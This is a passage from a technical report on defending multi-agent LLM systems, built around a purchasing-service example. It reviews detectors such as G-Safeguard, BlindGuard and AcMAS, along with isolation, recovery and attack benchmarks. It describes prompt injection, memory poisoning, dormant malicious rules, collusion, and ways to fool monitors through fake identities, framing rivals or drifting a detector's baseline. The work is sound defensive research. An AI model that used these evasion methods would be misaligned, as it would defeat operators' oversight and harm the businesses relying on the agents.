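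A product needs only one rule for an attack type to be marked as covering it, and many of the rules are weak. Two of the products, Splunk and Elastic, publish risk scores for their rules. When Virkud and colleagues counted only high-risk rules, which analysts are more likely to act on, coverage fell from 52% to 25% for Splunk and from 48% to 26% for Elastic.

No product had a rule for 53 of the techniques, often for good reason. For 21 of those, the known detection methods don't work well. For example, attackers may study a company's public website before an attack, but customers read it too, so a rule to detect this would mostly raise false alarms. Similarly, the purchasing company could "cover" price-fixing with a rule that flags any supplier who wins three orders in a row. The matrix would then show price-fixing as covered, but the company would spend its time investigating suppliers who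 won because their prices were low.

Vendors also disagree about which technique a rule detects. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as a named piece of malware, for which at least two products had rules. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one. In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of the same Windows program, but Elastic's label suggests that an attacker is controlling the computer, while Splunk's suggests data theft. A buyer who combined the two products' coverage could count one defence as covering two techniques.

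*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, a 2024 analysis of MITRE's public product tests, suggests one reason why a mark for a technique means so little. The share of products that could see a given technique varied widely between rounds of tests. Attackers can carry out the same technique through different procedures, and each may need its own means of detection. The analysis recommends a finer unit than the technique. That helps, but attackers can always invent another procedure, so finer rows make the matrix longer without guaranteeing that it is complete.

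MITRE warns users against treating its catalogue as a bingo card, but a firm that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers read 90% coverage as "90% secure".

### What a defence claim should state

A mark in a cell leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know. Yang and colleagues propose that every claim about a defence state five things. The table applies them to the company's monitor for delivery records, which rejects a record about one firm if another firm's agent wrote it.

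| Part of the claim | What it states | The delivery-record monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Path target | The failure to prevent and the step of the attack path to break | Stops false records about rivals from influencing the choice of supplier, by keeping them out of the memory |
| Observation | What the defence can see | Each new record, its writer and the firm it names, but not the coordinator's summaries |
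| Intervention | What the defence can change, and when | Rejects a record before the memory stores it |
| Trust boundary | What must remain trustworthy | The registry knows which firm runs each agent, and every record passes through the monitor |
| Recovery | What the company can repair if the defence fails | The company can delete the record, but it can't tell which orders the record influenced |

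In an open system, the assumptions listed under "trust boundary" can fail during operation. If a new firm manages to register an agent in a rival's name, the monitor will accept the new firm's records about that rival.

Writing out the whole claim, rather than putting a plain "yes" beside "memory poisoning", exposes other weaknesses. The monitor checks only whether the writer is the firm named, so it accepts anything suppliers write about themselves. That includes the remark that the facilities department had approved an assembly service, which later cost the company €1,200.

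The observation entry often involves a compromise. A monitor beside one agent can read that agent's messages in detail but has little information about the rest of the system. A central monitor can follow an attack across many agents, but it may have only coarse logs, and the company has to trust it with a lot of sensitive information.

In their table of defences, Yang and colleagues describe the failures that detection addresses as "mechanism-specific" rather than giving a general list, because two detectors may monitor entirely different signs.

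### Blocking one step of an attack

Even an accurate claim about one step may say little about the whole attack. Yang and colleagues distinguish local protection from path closure, which requires that the attacker has no other route to the same failure. Suppose a dishonest supplier wants the company to buy a service that nobody requested. It has at least three routes:

- It puts a false claim of approval in a quote, which the coordinator reads.
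- It puts the claim in a delivery report, which reaches the coordinator through the shared memory.
- It posts the claim on a review website, which the coordinator reads before choosing.

A perfect filter on quotes blocks one route, but the supplier can still use either of the other two. The filter's mark for "false claims in quotes" is correct, yet the company's spending is no safer from a supplier who knows about the filter.

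All three routes pass from the coordinator to the payment agent. The company could therefore add a single check there, requiring the employee to confirm every item on the order before payment. If the employee reads the list properly, this check blocks all three routes and any other route through the coordinator that leads to an unrequested item.

The check doesn't block every way of violating the spending property. A thief with an employee's password can also confirm the items. A false bank account number in the shared memory would get through too, because the items on the order would be correct and only the payee would be wrong. To find such routes, the analyst has to trace backwards from the failure, as with an attack tree. A coverage matrix doesn't show these routes, because it lists attack types separately and doesn't record which ones lead to the same failure.

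### Several checks with the same blind spot

Companies often respond to an imperfect defence by adding more. Suppose three checks examine every quote in turn, and each catches 60% of malicious ones. If the checks fail independently, a malicious quote gets past all three with probability $0.4^3 = 0.064$, so together they catch 93.6%. If all three miss the same 40%, together they still catch only 60%.

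Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose that none of the three can recognise a quarter of malicious quotes, and that each independently catches 80% of the rest. Each check still catches 60% overall, since $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. Together they catch

$$0.75 \times (1 - 0.2^3) = 0.744,$$

or 74.4%. A hundred such checks could never catch more than 75%. An attacker who discovers the blind spot can send only quotes of that kind, and then the checks catch none of them.

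Checks are likely to miss the same attacks if they use the same language model or look at the same evidence. For example, three filters that each read one quote at a time will all miss the six chair quotes.

The application and kernel evidence in King and colleagues' experiments are more complementary. Application evidence was weak against theft through logs, but kernel evidence was strong. Kernel evidence was weaker against misleading references in retrieved documents (0.70, compared with 0.91 for application evidence), because the attack changes only text and leaves no distinctive trace in the operating system. When both were used together, the average score was above 0.83 for all 12 kinds of attack.

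But King and colleagues list three classes of attack that leave no recognisable sign in either kind: a tool that returns false content, signals hidden in the timing of requests, and messages hidden in blank spaces. False content is an obvious risk for the purchasing service, because a supplier's tool could report stock that doesn't exist. Further analysis of the same two logs wouldn't reveal this, so the company would need other evidence, such as a phone call to the warehouse.

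## What can detection and isolation do against each attack type?

The company can phone a warehouse to check one doubtful quote, but it can't do this for every message its agents receive, so it needs automatic detectors for routine traffic. A detector can only find attacks that leave a trace in the data it examines. Published detectors use four kinds of data: message content, communication patterns, agents' behaviour over time, and the internal activity of agents' language models.

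### Four kinds of signal

**Message content.** A filter can check each quote for an instruction aimed at the coordinator. It has little evidence of an attack when every message is harmless by itself, as with the six chair quotes. Yang and colleagues add that content can't establish whether two agents are independent, because agents can coordinate through messages that look innocent.

Reading everything is expensive, so a company might prefer to monitor only metadata, such as which tool an agent called and when. That would reveal a flood of messages, but according to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), attacks on tool calls mostly change what the calls mean and leave the metadata as it was. Many detectors that do read the content convert an agent's whole response into a single list of numbers, and *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent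 Systems* (2025) warns that this can hide subtle attacks. In a long quote, for example, one altered sentence about bank details might barely change the numbers.

A communication graph, which records who sends what to whom, helps to trace an instruction that spreads. *GRAD* (2026) links an agent's operations in a similar graph to find attacks whose harmful intent is spread over several steps. A communication graph reveals less about a dishonest supplier who sends one quote to the coordinator, just as honest suppliers do. It also leaves out anything that happens outside the recorded messages, such as a phone call between the owners of two supplier agents.

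Comparing an agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour can expose a rug pull once the behaviour changes, and a year of orders can show that three rivals have been taking turns. Newcomers have no past to compare, and a cheat can become a newcomer again by changing its name. A clean record can also mislead. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that behaves normally for months because its malicious rule activates only when a particular combination of meanings appears.

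**Internal activations.** A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces text. An attack may disturb these activations even when the text looks ordinary, but only someone with access to the running model can read them.

### How a graph-based detector works

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, describe a detector that checks a group of agents after each round of conversation:

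1. It converts what each agent has said into a list of numbers that represents the meaning, and does the same for the messages between agents.
2. It builds a graph with agents as points and messages as the links between them.
3. A graph neural network updates each agent's numbers using the messages it received and the numbers of the agents that sent them. After several updates, an agent's numbers also reflect its surroundings.
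4. The network estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.
5. Before the next round, the system cuts the outgoing links of the suspects.

The network learns from simulated conversations in which the researchers have labelled the compromised agents. Real systems rarely come with such labels, so *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on normal conversations only. It adds random noise to the numbers that represent some honest agents and trains the detector to separate these simulated attackers from the rest. In use, BlindGuard scores each agent by how little it resembles the whole group, then cuts the suspects' incoming and outgoing links.

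Miao and colleagues tested both detectors on groups of agents running GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave a wrong answer after three rounds, averaged over four network layouts.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts (general-knowledge questions) | 42% | 19% | 25% |
| Malicious tool output | 44% | 7% | 15% |
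| Poisoned memory | 23% | 4% | 8% |

The detectors mainly stop an attack from spreading. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested misleading prompts on a chain of agents, 29% of the agents were already wrong or malicious in the first round. After three rounds, the figure was 46% without the G-Safeguard defence and 28% with it, so G-Safeguard prevented the increase but did not reverse the initial damage. Its effect also depends on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks compromised more agents with G-Safeguard than without it in all four layouts (29% compared with 21% in the chain).

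Unfamiliar attacks are harder to detect. Miao and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on poisoned memory. When it had trained on that attack, it had about a 95% chance of ranking a compromised agent above an honest one. When it had trained on misleading prompts instead, the chance fell to about 61%. BlindGuard had a 76% chance of ranking them correctly.

These results also depend on knowing the number of attackers, which wouldn't be known in an open system. Each main test had exactly three compromised agents, and Miao and colleagues had the detectors flag the three most suspicious. With the detectors set to flag three agents, a group without attackers would lose three honest agents, and a group with ten attackers would keep at least seven.

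Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on groups of eight agents and used it on groups of up to 80 without retraining. In a group of 65, it reduced the share of compromised agents from 51% to 12%. The researchers also expect it to handle constantly changing connections between agents, but this is an inference from the results on larger groups.

### Reading activations instead of messages

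Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, published in July 2026, look inside the agents' models. Their system, AcMAS, first records activations from about 100 normal runs. It takes the numbers from the model's last layer at the end of each response, scales each list to the same length and averages them. The average, $\mu$, represents normal reasoning. For a new response with activations $h$, AcMAS calculates

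$$\delta = 1 - \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}\cdot\mu,$$

and flags the agent if $\delta$ exceeds 0.12. It then tries to repair the agent. It moves the activations part of the way towards $\mu$ and has the model write its response again. The size of the move grows from nothing at $\delta = 0.12$ to the full distance at $\delta = 0.35$. At $\delta = 0.20$, for example, AcMAS moves them about 35% of the way.

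Xu and colleagues tested systems of 8 to 80 agents, with up to 40% of the agents attacking. The attacks used misleading text written in an ordinary style, manipulated tool output and poisoned memory. The main baselines were G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, and the tests also included two general-purpose graph anomaly detectors.

The F1 score measures detection by combining the share of attackers found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. When agents worked in coordinated rounds, AcMAS averaged 0.94, G-Safeguard 0.72 and BlindGuard 0.56. When each agent worked at its own pace, AcMAS still scored 0.93, while G-Safeguard fell to 0.38 according to the paper's summary, or 0.43 according to the average of the paper's detailed results. Graph-based detectors do worse in this setting because they rely on every agent finishing a round before the next begins.

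AcMAS also completed 97% of tasks (98% elsewhere in the paper), compared with 83% for G-Safeguard and 78% for BlindGuard, which both isolate suspected agents. A task counts as complete if the system produces any final answer, right or wrong, so accuracy is more informative. On general-knowledge questions, the agents answered 98.9% correctly without an attack and 16.1% under attack. AcMAS restored accuracy to 98.6%, and G-Safeguard to 78.9%.

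The repair may not work as well in the purchasing service. In one of the paper's examples, someone plants a false birthplace for J. R. R. Tolkien in an agent's memory, and AcMAS steers the agent back to the right answer. The model had probably learned Tolkien's birthplace in training, but it can't have learned a supplier's current bank account number, so moving its activations towards normal wouldn't supply the correct one. The false record would also remain in the agent's memory.

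A change of task can also defeat the detector. When Xu and colleagues built $\mu$ from general-knowledge questions and then used it on two other kinds of task, AcMAS at first flagged every honest agent. For tasks involving tools, false alarms fell to 7% only after they added 300 normal runs of the new kind to the original 100. They say that starting again with 50 to 100 runs of the new kind would be enough, but somebody has to notice the change first. In an open system, a newcomer may bring a new kind of task at any time.

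The largest obstacle to using AcMAS is access to agents' activations. The purchasing company could use it on its own coordinator if the coordinator runs an open-weight model, because whoever runs such a model can read its activations. It can't read the activations of a supplier's agent on the supplier's computer, and a dishonest supplier could send false ones if asked. Xu and colleagues argue that many organisations run open-weight models locally for sensitive work, where AcMAS would be useful. Using it this way protects a company's own agents from outsiders, but it doesn't reveal which outsiders are hostile.

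### When is it possible to identify the culprit?

For much simpler agents, control theorists have proved when a group can identify its misbehaving members. Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, study agents that each hold a number and repeatedly replace it with a weighted average of their own number and their neighbours'. If every agent follows the rule, the numbers converge. A single agent that never changes its number can pull the group to any value it chooses.

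Whether the other agents can identify the misbehaving ones depends on the network's connectivity, which is the number of separate routes that link any two agents. Pasqualetti and colleagues distinguish faulty agents, which don't collude, from malicious ones, which know the network and may work together. A connectivity of $k+1$ is enough to identify $k$ faulty agents (three routes for two agents), but identifying $k$ malicious agents requires $2k+1$ (five routes for two agents).

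Malice requires more routes because a malicious agent can hide which agent is lying. Suppose agent A learns about a distant part of the network only through B and C, and B is malicious. B can choose its lies so that A receives exactly the numbers it would have received if B were honest and C were lying. A can tell that something is wrong but not which of them to isolate. With a third route through D, this almost never works.

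An agent can start with a false number and then follow the rule perfectly. However many routes there are, the others can catch this lie only if they know which starting numbers are plausible. In a group of ten agents with equal influence, one that inflates its starting number by €100 raises the final average by €10.

The proof does not carry over to language-model agents, for several reasons:

- It defines misbehaviour as any departure from a known linear rule. No such rule determines what a language model should write, and two honest agents may answer the same question differently.
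- It assumes that each agent sends the same number to all its neighbours. A supplier agent can tell different customers different things. If everyone is directly connected, this assumption lets an honest agent identify any number of culprits, far beyond the one-third limit for Byzantine faults.
- Exact identification requires every agent to know the whole network and do a lot of computation. In an open system, the network may change before they finish.

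The reasoning about routes is still a useful rough guide. The payment agent learns about orders only through the coordinator, so it can't tell when the coordinator is lying. If the employee also sent a confirmation directly, the payment agent would have a second route and could notice a contradiction, but it couldn't tell which message was wrong.

Some covert coordination can't be detected from messages even when every message is visible, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out, so limits on what agents can do, such as spending caps and fixed message formats, have to contain the harm. *AgentSys* (2026) lets only structured data of an agreed form pass from agents that handle untrusted content to the main agent. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, attackers who knew about the defence, including a program that refined its attack after each failure, had limited success.

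### What should the company cut off?

When a detector raises an alarm, the company can isolate a message, a connection, an agent or a credential.

| What it isolates | Effect on a dishonest supplier | What can continue | Cost if the supplier is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | One quote doesn't reach the coordinator | The supplier rewords it and tries again | One lost quote |
| Connection | The supplier can't message the coordinator | It can still write to the shared memory | It can't bid |
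| Agent | The agent can't do anything in the service | Its earlier records still influence orders | The service loses anything only that agent could provide |
| Credential | It can't write to the memory | It can still send persuasive quotes | Its delivery records are out of date until it gets a new credential |

Blocking a message is the least disruptive response, but the system has to do it before delivery. Yang and colleagues describe SAIGuard, a defence that predicts how a message would change the recipient and can block it in time.

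Which attacks isolation can stop depends on the direction of the links it cuts. G-Safeguard cuts only a suspect's outgoing links, which is enough to stop it spreading an instruction. The suspect still receives messages, however, so a supplier could keep collecting its rivals' prices. BlindGuard cuts links in both directions, which would stop that too.

Removing a whole agent can stop the work. Xu and colleagues tested this on questions that five specialised agents had to answer together, each doing one step. They kept AcMAS's detector but removed suspected agents instead of repairing them. Task completion fell from 0.98 to 0.68, although detection was equally good. The loss would be smaller where agents are interchangeable, like the purchasing service's twenty chair suppliers, but the service can't order anything without its coordinator.

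Revoking a credential is most useful when the danger comes from what an agent is authorised to do. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) calls fast revocation the main way to contain a suspected compromise, and recommends credentials that expire quickly in case revocation comes late. If a hijacked coordinator places a €5,000 order every ten minutes and nobody notices for three hours, the company could lose €90,000 on 18 orders. If the coordinator's credential expires after half an hour and only an employee can renew it, the company loses at most €15,000 on three orders, even if every detector fails.

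### Why most isolated agents may be honest

In its tests, AcMAS caught about 95% of malicious agents and wrongly flagged about 5% of honest ones. In a registry of 1,000 agents, 10 of them malicious, a detector with those rates would flag an average of 9.5 malicious agents and 49.5 honest ones. If the registry isolated all 59, only about 16% of the isolated agents would be malicious.

In general, if a share $p$ of agents is malicious, the detector catches a share $d$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest agents, then the malicious share of those flagged is

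$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

The same detector looks much better when attackers are common. If 40% of the agents were malicious, as in the most hostile of Xu and colleagues' standard tests, about 93% of the flagged agents would be malicious. If only 1% were malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for even half of the flagged agents to be malicious.

Repeated checks make it more likely that an honest agent will be flagged. If an honest agent has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in each round, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten rounds. A registry that permanently removed agents after a single alarm would eventually remove most of its honest members.

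A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the registry holds back a flagged agent's messages for a few minutes and runs another detector with the same error rates. If the two detectors err independently, about 9 malicious and 2.5 honest agents fail both checks, so 78% of those flagged twice are malicious. If both detectors wrongly flag the same unusual writing style, the second check removes far fewer false alarms. The first response should therefore be mild and easy to reverse, and removal should require stronger evidence.

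### Getting an honest agent isolated

An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. A supplier that uses them to get three rivals suspended on the day of a large order may gain more than it would by planting a hidden instruction.

An attacker with many identities can defeat a detector that looks for unusual agents. Suppose nine supplier agents send quotes. One firm runs six of them and words their quotes almost identically, while the other three are honest and independent. Suppose also that the similarity between two quotes, where 1 means identical, is 0.9 within the firm's six, 0.6 among the independents and 0.5 across the two groups. BlindGuard's rule averages each agent's similarity to all nine, including itself, and treats a low average as unusual. The firm's agents score about 0.78 and the independents about 0.58, so a detector that flags the three most unusual agents isolates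 all three honest suppliers. BlindGuard processes the text with a trained network before comparing it, so its actual scores would differ, but the weakness comes from treating the majority as normal.

The attacker can also frame a rival by sending its agent a customer question that contains a malicious instruction. If the rival's agent repeats the question in its reply to the coordinator, a content filter finds the instruction in the rival's message. Blocking that message is sensible, but suspending the rival punishes the wrong firm. To avoid this, the company would have to trace the text back to where it first appeared.

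Attackers can also slowly change what the detector regards as normal. When agents work in rounds, AcMAS updates its average after each round, using the agents it has just judged to be normal. Attackers that stay slightly below the threshold become part of that average and could move it, perhaps far enough that honest agents start to look abnormal. Xu and colleagues say that such gradual attacks remain an open challenge and suggest admitting only responses that the detector judges normal, but this wouldn't keep out an attacker who stays below the threshold.

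### What isolation leaves behind

The supplier agent in the earlier example wrote a false bank account number into the shared memory. By the time the company removes the agent, the coordinator may have paid one of the three orders that contain the number. The coordinator may also have given a helper agent permission to change payment details, which the supplier requested to speed up a refund. Removing the supplier would undo neither the payment nor the permission. Yang and colleagues note that even revoking the original credential may not recover authority that an agent has already passed on, so the company would have to find the helper and revoke its permission separately.

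Deleting the false record may not be enough to clear the coordinator either. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that restoring a database doesn't remove corrupted reasoning from the text a model is working with. The coordinator could write the number back into the memory, so the company needs to restart the coordinator without the contaminated text.

It also has to find the copies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measures how complete a repair is against the affected items that somebody has discovered. If the company finds and corrects nine copies, it can report a complete repair while three others remain in old summaries. The survey therefore recommends that users, operators and auditors be able to challenge the result and reopen the repair.

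Restoring a backup avoids some of this searching, provided the attacker couldn't reach the backup. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested eight attacks on agents' stored files. Backups outside the agent's control restored the files every time, while backups within its reach failed when the attack destroyed them too. Each successful restoration also deleted the one legitimate update the testers had added. The purchasing company would lose legitimate delivery records if it went back to last week's memory. If the attack began with a dormant rule months ago, last week's backup may also contain that rule.

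Restoring an earlier memory can cause new harm outside the database. The bank has made the first payment, but the restored memory may list that order as unpaid. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that an agent often words its request slightly differently after a restoration, so the outside service treats it as new. The company could pay twice, or bring back a permission it had revoked. To prevent this, it needs a record of payments and revocations that a restoration can't change. Only 27 of the 435 works on long-running agents that the survey examined offered any way to roll back.

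### Attack types and responses

The table applies this evidence to the main attack types. The experiments above directly tested only misleading text, manipulated tool output and poisoned memory, so the other rows are judgements.

| Attack type | Detection | Isolation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in outside text | Message content, or activations if the company runs the model | Block the message before the model reads it | Cancel any orders that resulted |
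| Instruction that spreads between agents | Communication graph | Cut the links of infected agents, starting with the best connected | Clean every memory it reached and restart the agents |
| Harmless parts that combine | A graph of the whole task; single messages look normal | Stop the combined plan | Undo completed steps where possible |
| False record in shared memory | Content checked against the record's source | Revoke the writer's access | Correct the record and all its copies |
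| Borrowed authority | The chain of requests behind an action | Revoke the credential | Revoke permissions passed to others and try to reverse payments |
| One firm with many identities | Ownership records; message content is unreliable | Suspend all the firm's agents | Repeat the choices they influenced |
| Covert collusion | Behaviour over time in some cases, nothing in others | Hard to justify without evidence, so limit the harm in advance | Ask new suppliers to quote |
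| Leak of a price or budget | Access logs, if the leak went through them | Revoke access to prevent further leaks | The secret is out, so change the budget or ask for new quotes |
| Flood of messages | Message counts | Block the sender | Clear the queue and process delayed orders |
| Rug pull or dormant rule | Behaviour over time, but only after it changes | Remove the agent and revoke its credentials | Search other agents and backups for the same rule |

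## How is coverage measured by experiment?

Most of the responses suggested for the company's attack types are judgements about what ought to work. To test them, the company has to attack a copy of its system in which no real money can move. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) describes this kind of evaluation as turning threat models into repeatable tests. The result is measured coverage, the share of attacks of each type that a defence stops.

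### From threat model to test plan

The plan starts with pairs of attack type and starting position, because the same attack may need a different defence depending on where it begins. A false bank account number in the shared memory might come from a supplier agent, whose write access the company can revoke. It might also come from someone who controls the memory and can ignore such restrictions. The company should try at least one attack for every pair possible in its system, which might mean twelve pairs for its eight attack types.

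Each pair needs a success condition that testers can check without trusting what the agents say. For the spending property, the condition could be that the test bank records a payment no employee requested. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) follows this rule in tests on a single agent and counts an attack as successful only if something really changes, such as money moving in a ledger.

The testers then need four kinds of run.

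| Attacks | Defences | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | How many ordinary orders the system completes |
| Every pair | None | Whether each attack works at all |
| None | Each one alone, then all together | How much ordinary work the defences prevent |
| Every pair | Each one alone, then all together | How many attacks the defences stop |

The undefended attacks are easy to leave out, but the others mean little without them. If a hidden instruction never fools the unprotected coordinator, a filter that "stops" it a hundred times out of a hundred has achieved nothing. When an attack of type $i$ succeeds at a rate $u_i$ without a defence and $a_i$ with it, the measured coverage for that type is

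$$m_i = 1 - \frac{a_i}{u_i}.$$

With three defences there are five configurations (none, each alone, and all together). At 100 attempts for each of the twelve pairs in each configuration, the company needs 6,000 attack runs. If all 100 attempts on a pair fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. When every attempt fails, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ attempts, so showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successes.

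The company also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes a model or a prompt. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping the model, settings and tools fixed for each run, and gives the example of rejecting any update that raises the success rate of one attack type by more than two percentage points. That limit needs large samples, because with 50 attempts per type, two extra successes would exceed it, and chance alone will often produce two.

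Testers should also keep the shared memory between orders. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) points out that a benchmark that resets everything between tasks can't detect memory poisoning. Of the 25 benchmark papers in the survey, 14 tested attacks through tool responses, one tested persistent memory and none tested messages between agents.

### Why ordinary work needs its own score

The number of attacks a defence stops doesn't show whether the agent can still do its ordinary work. In Yin's tests, a strongly worded warning in the agent's instructions stopped all 360 attacks, but the agent completed none of its 20 ordinary tasks. A gate that required a recorded confirmation before any risky action also stopped all 360 attacks, and the agent completed all 20 tasks.

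*Kairos* (2026) reports a similar pattern on open-ended tasks for a single agent. Two of the tested defences let few attacks through, but the agent under attack completed only 0.6% of its tasks with one and 5.8% with the other.

A single score for security and usefulness hides the trade-off between them. *Kairos* multiplies the share of ordinary tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail. Its own defence scores 51, and a simpler one called sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, scores 44. With sandwiching, the agent completes more ordinary tasks (63% compared with 52%), but 31% of attacks succeed instead of 2%. A company that handles payments and one that summarises news might reasonably choose different defences.

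### Fourteen attack types against six agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, carried out much of such a plan on a system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator, like the purchasing service's coordinator, directs five specialists that retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. The attacker controls content that the agents read but does not control any of the agents. They tested 14 attack types in four categories, with 50 attack texts for each type. They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted scope.

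They tested four defences:

- **Signing:** every message between agents carries a signature and a record of its origin, and agents quarantine unsigned messages.
- **Sanitising:** a filter at each agent's boundary checks the format and length of messages and looks for instructions.
- **Scoped permissions:** the infrastructure lets each agent use only the tools its role requires.
- **Anomaly detection:** a separate monitor looks for unexpected patterns of communication.

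The table shows the attack success rate for each category. In the baseline system, the only defence is written instructions telling agents to refuse unauthorised requests.

| Category | Attack types | Instructions only | Signing | Sanitising | Permissions | Anomaly detection | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool output | 4 | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
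| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Cascades through the orchestrator | 3 | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Measured coverage ranges from 80% for user input to 96% for messages between agents. In tests of each defence alone, signing provided most of the protection against attacks through messages between agents, some protection against cascades and none against attacks through user input or tool output.

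Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The last column averages 3.2% instead of 4.2% when weighted by the number of attack types. With 50 attempts for each of four types, or 200 in total, a 1.2% success rate would mean 2.4 successful attacks, so the paper must have used other sample sizes or an average it doesn't describe. Sanitising also makes no difference to attacks through messages between agents, although the filter examines all of those messages and its length limit targets one of the attacks in that category. The broad result that the defences stopped nearly nine in ten of these attacks is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

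The samples are too small to rank individual attack types. The most successful one, instructions hidden in retrieved documents, worked 48% of the time, but with 50 attempts the true rate could plausibly be from 34% to 62%. Paul and Nandy also ran each attack type on three models and reported the highest rate, which overstates how often the attacks work. If an attack's true success rate were 30% on all three models, the highest of the three measured rates would average about 35%. The models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

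A more serious problem is that the team never adapted its attacks to the four defences. Two security researchers wrote the first examples by hand, and the team used templates to produce variations. It then revised the attacks that failed against the starting system until they were better at evading the agents' written instructions, and kept the set fixed after that. The improvement therefore looks larger than it would against an attacker who kept adapting. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better.

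Signing would probably help less in an open system, because a fraudster's supplier agent has its own valid key.

The experiment's results don't include how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed. They do include a false-positive rate of 2.3% for the sanitising filter, and a typical job involves 15 messages between agents. If 2.3% is the rate per message and errors are independent, the filter would wrongly flag at least one message in about 29% of honest jobs. A company deciding whether to install the filter would care a great deal about whether those jobs still finish.

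### One system, several success rates

An attack success rate depends on what testers count as an attempt and what they count as a success.

| | Run A | Run B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages sent | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Messages the coordinator obeyed | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrongful payments | 1 | 0 (the payment agent refused) | 1 |

If an attempt is one message and success means that the coordinator obeys, the success rate is 5 in 50, or 10%. If success means a wrongful payment, the rate is 1 in 50, or 2%. If an attempt is a whole run and success means that the supplier gets money, the rate is 1 in 2, or 50%. All three figures are correct, but the choice of measure changes which run looks worse. The coordinator obeyed far more often in run B, but the company lost money only in run A.

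A low rate per message can therefore go with a high rate per run. If each message succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ messages succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At Paul and Nandy's final rate of 4.2%, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once about 58% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, so this is only a rough guide.

Yang and colleagues reviewed 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Thirteen calculate an attack success rate, but they use different units and success conditions, so a 60% rate in one can't be compared or averaged with a 60% rate in another. Yang and colleagues recommend stating the unit in the name, as in "per-message" or "per-run" rate, and measuring each stage separately when an attack has to pass through several agents. In the example, measuring each stage would show that the payment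 agent protected the company in run B.

### What published evaluations leave out

The same review shows that researchers tend to leave some attacker positions out of their tests. Of the 44 works in its table, 34 test an attacker who controls a member agent, 15 a malicious user, 10 an outsider and 10 someone who controls shared infrastructure. Only three test all four positions.

Few of the works isolate the effect of interaction. Yang and colleagues identified 21 that test attacks which could also work on a single agent, and only six of those compare the results with a single agent's. Another comparison, which keeps all the agents but changes how they are connected, would have suited 36 of the works, and 12 made it. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) proposes building the single-agent comparison into every benchmark by giving some malicious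 inputs to one agent and others to a chain of agents, then averaging over repeated runs.

Only 18 of the 44 state exactly how many agents took part. For the rest, readers can't work out what share of the agents was malicious, so they can't check a claim that the system tolerates a certain share. Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44.

### Two benchmarks for agents that work together

The company can use a benchmark instead of writing every test itself. Two recent benchmarks focus on interaction between agents. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests weaknesses in the A2A protocol, and *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a malicious instruction gets once it is inside a group of agents.

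| | A2ASecBench | ACIArena |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,800 tasks, 300 of them benign | 1,356 cases, each combining a benign task with an attack |
| Attacks | 6 | 28 |
| Where attacks enter | Registry, task management, files and results | Agents' inputs, an agent's own instructions, messages in transit |
| Systems tested | A2A's official sample system, set up for travel, healthcare and finance | Six research systems for mathematics, code, science and medicine |
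| Purchasing threats it resembles | Lookalike suppliers, floods of unfinished requests | Hidden instructions, leaked budgets |

Five of the six attacks in A2ASecBench succeeded every time against the unprotected system. Li and colleagues then added a commercial guardrail, which cut the success rate of forged requests for internal files to between 23% and 48%, depending on the domain. Floods of half-finished tasks still succeeded 85% to 91% of the time. The guardrail could detect a suspicious file address, but each request in a flood looks normal.

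Li and colleagues chose a different success condition for each attack, so the six rates shouldn't be ranked against each other. For example, an attack that hides a script in a document counts as successful when a harmless marker reaches the client agent, even though no script has yet run in a browser. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) addresses this limitation with a benchmark that follows protocol attacks through long tasks to a verified consequence.

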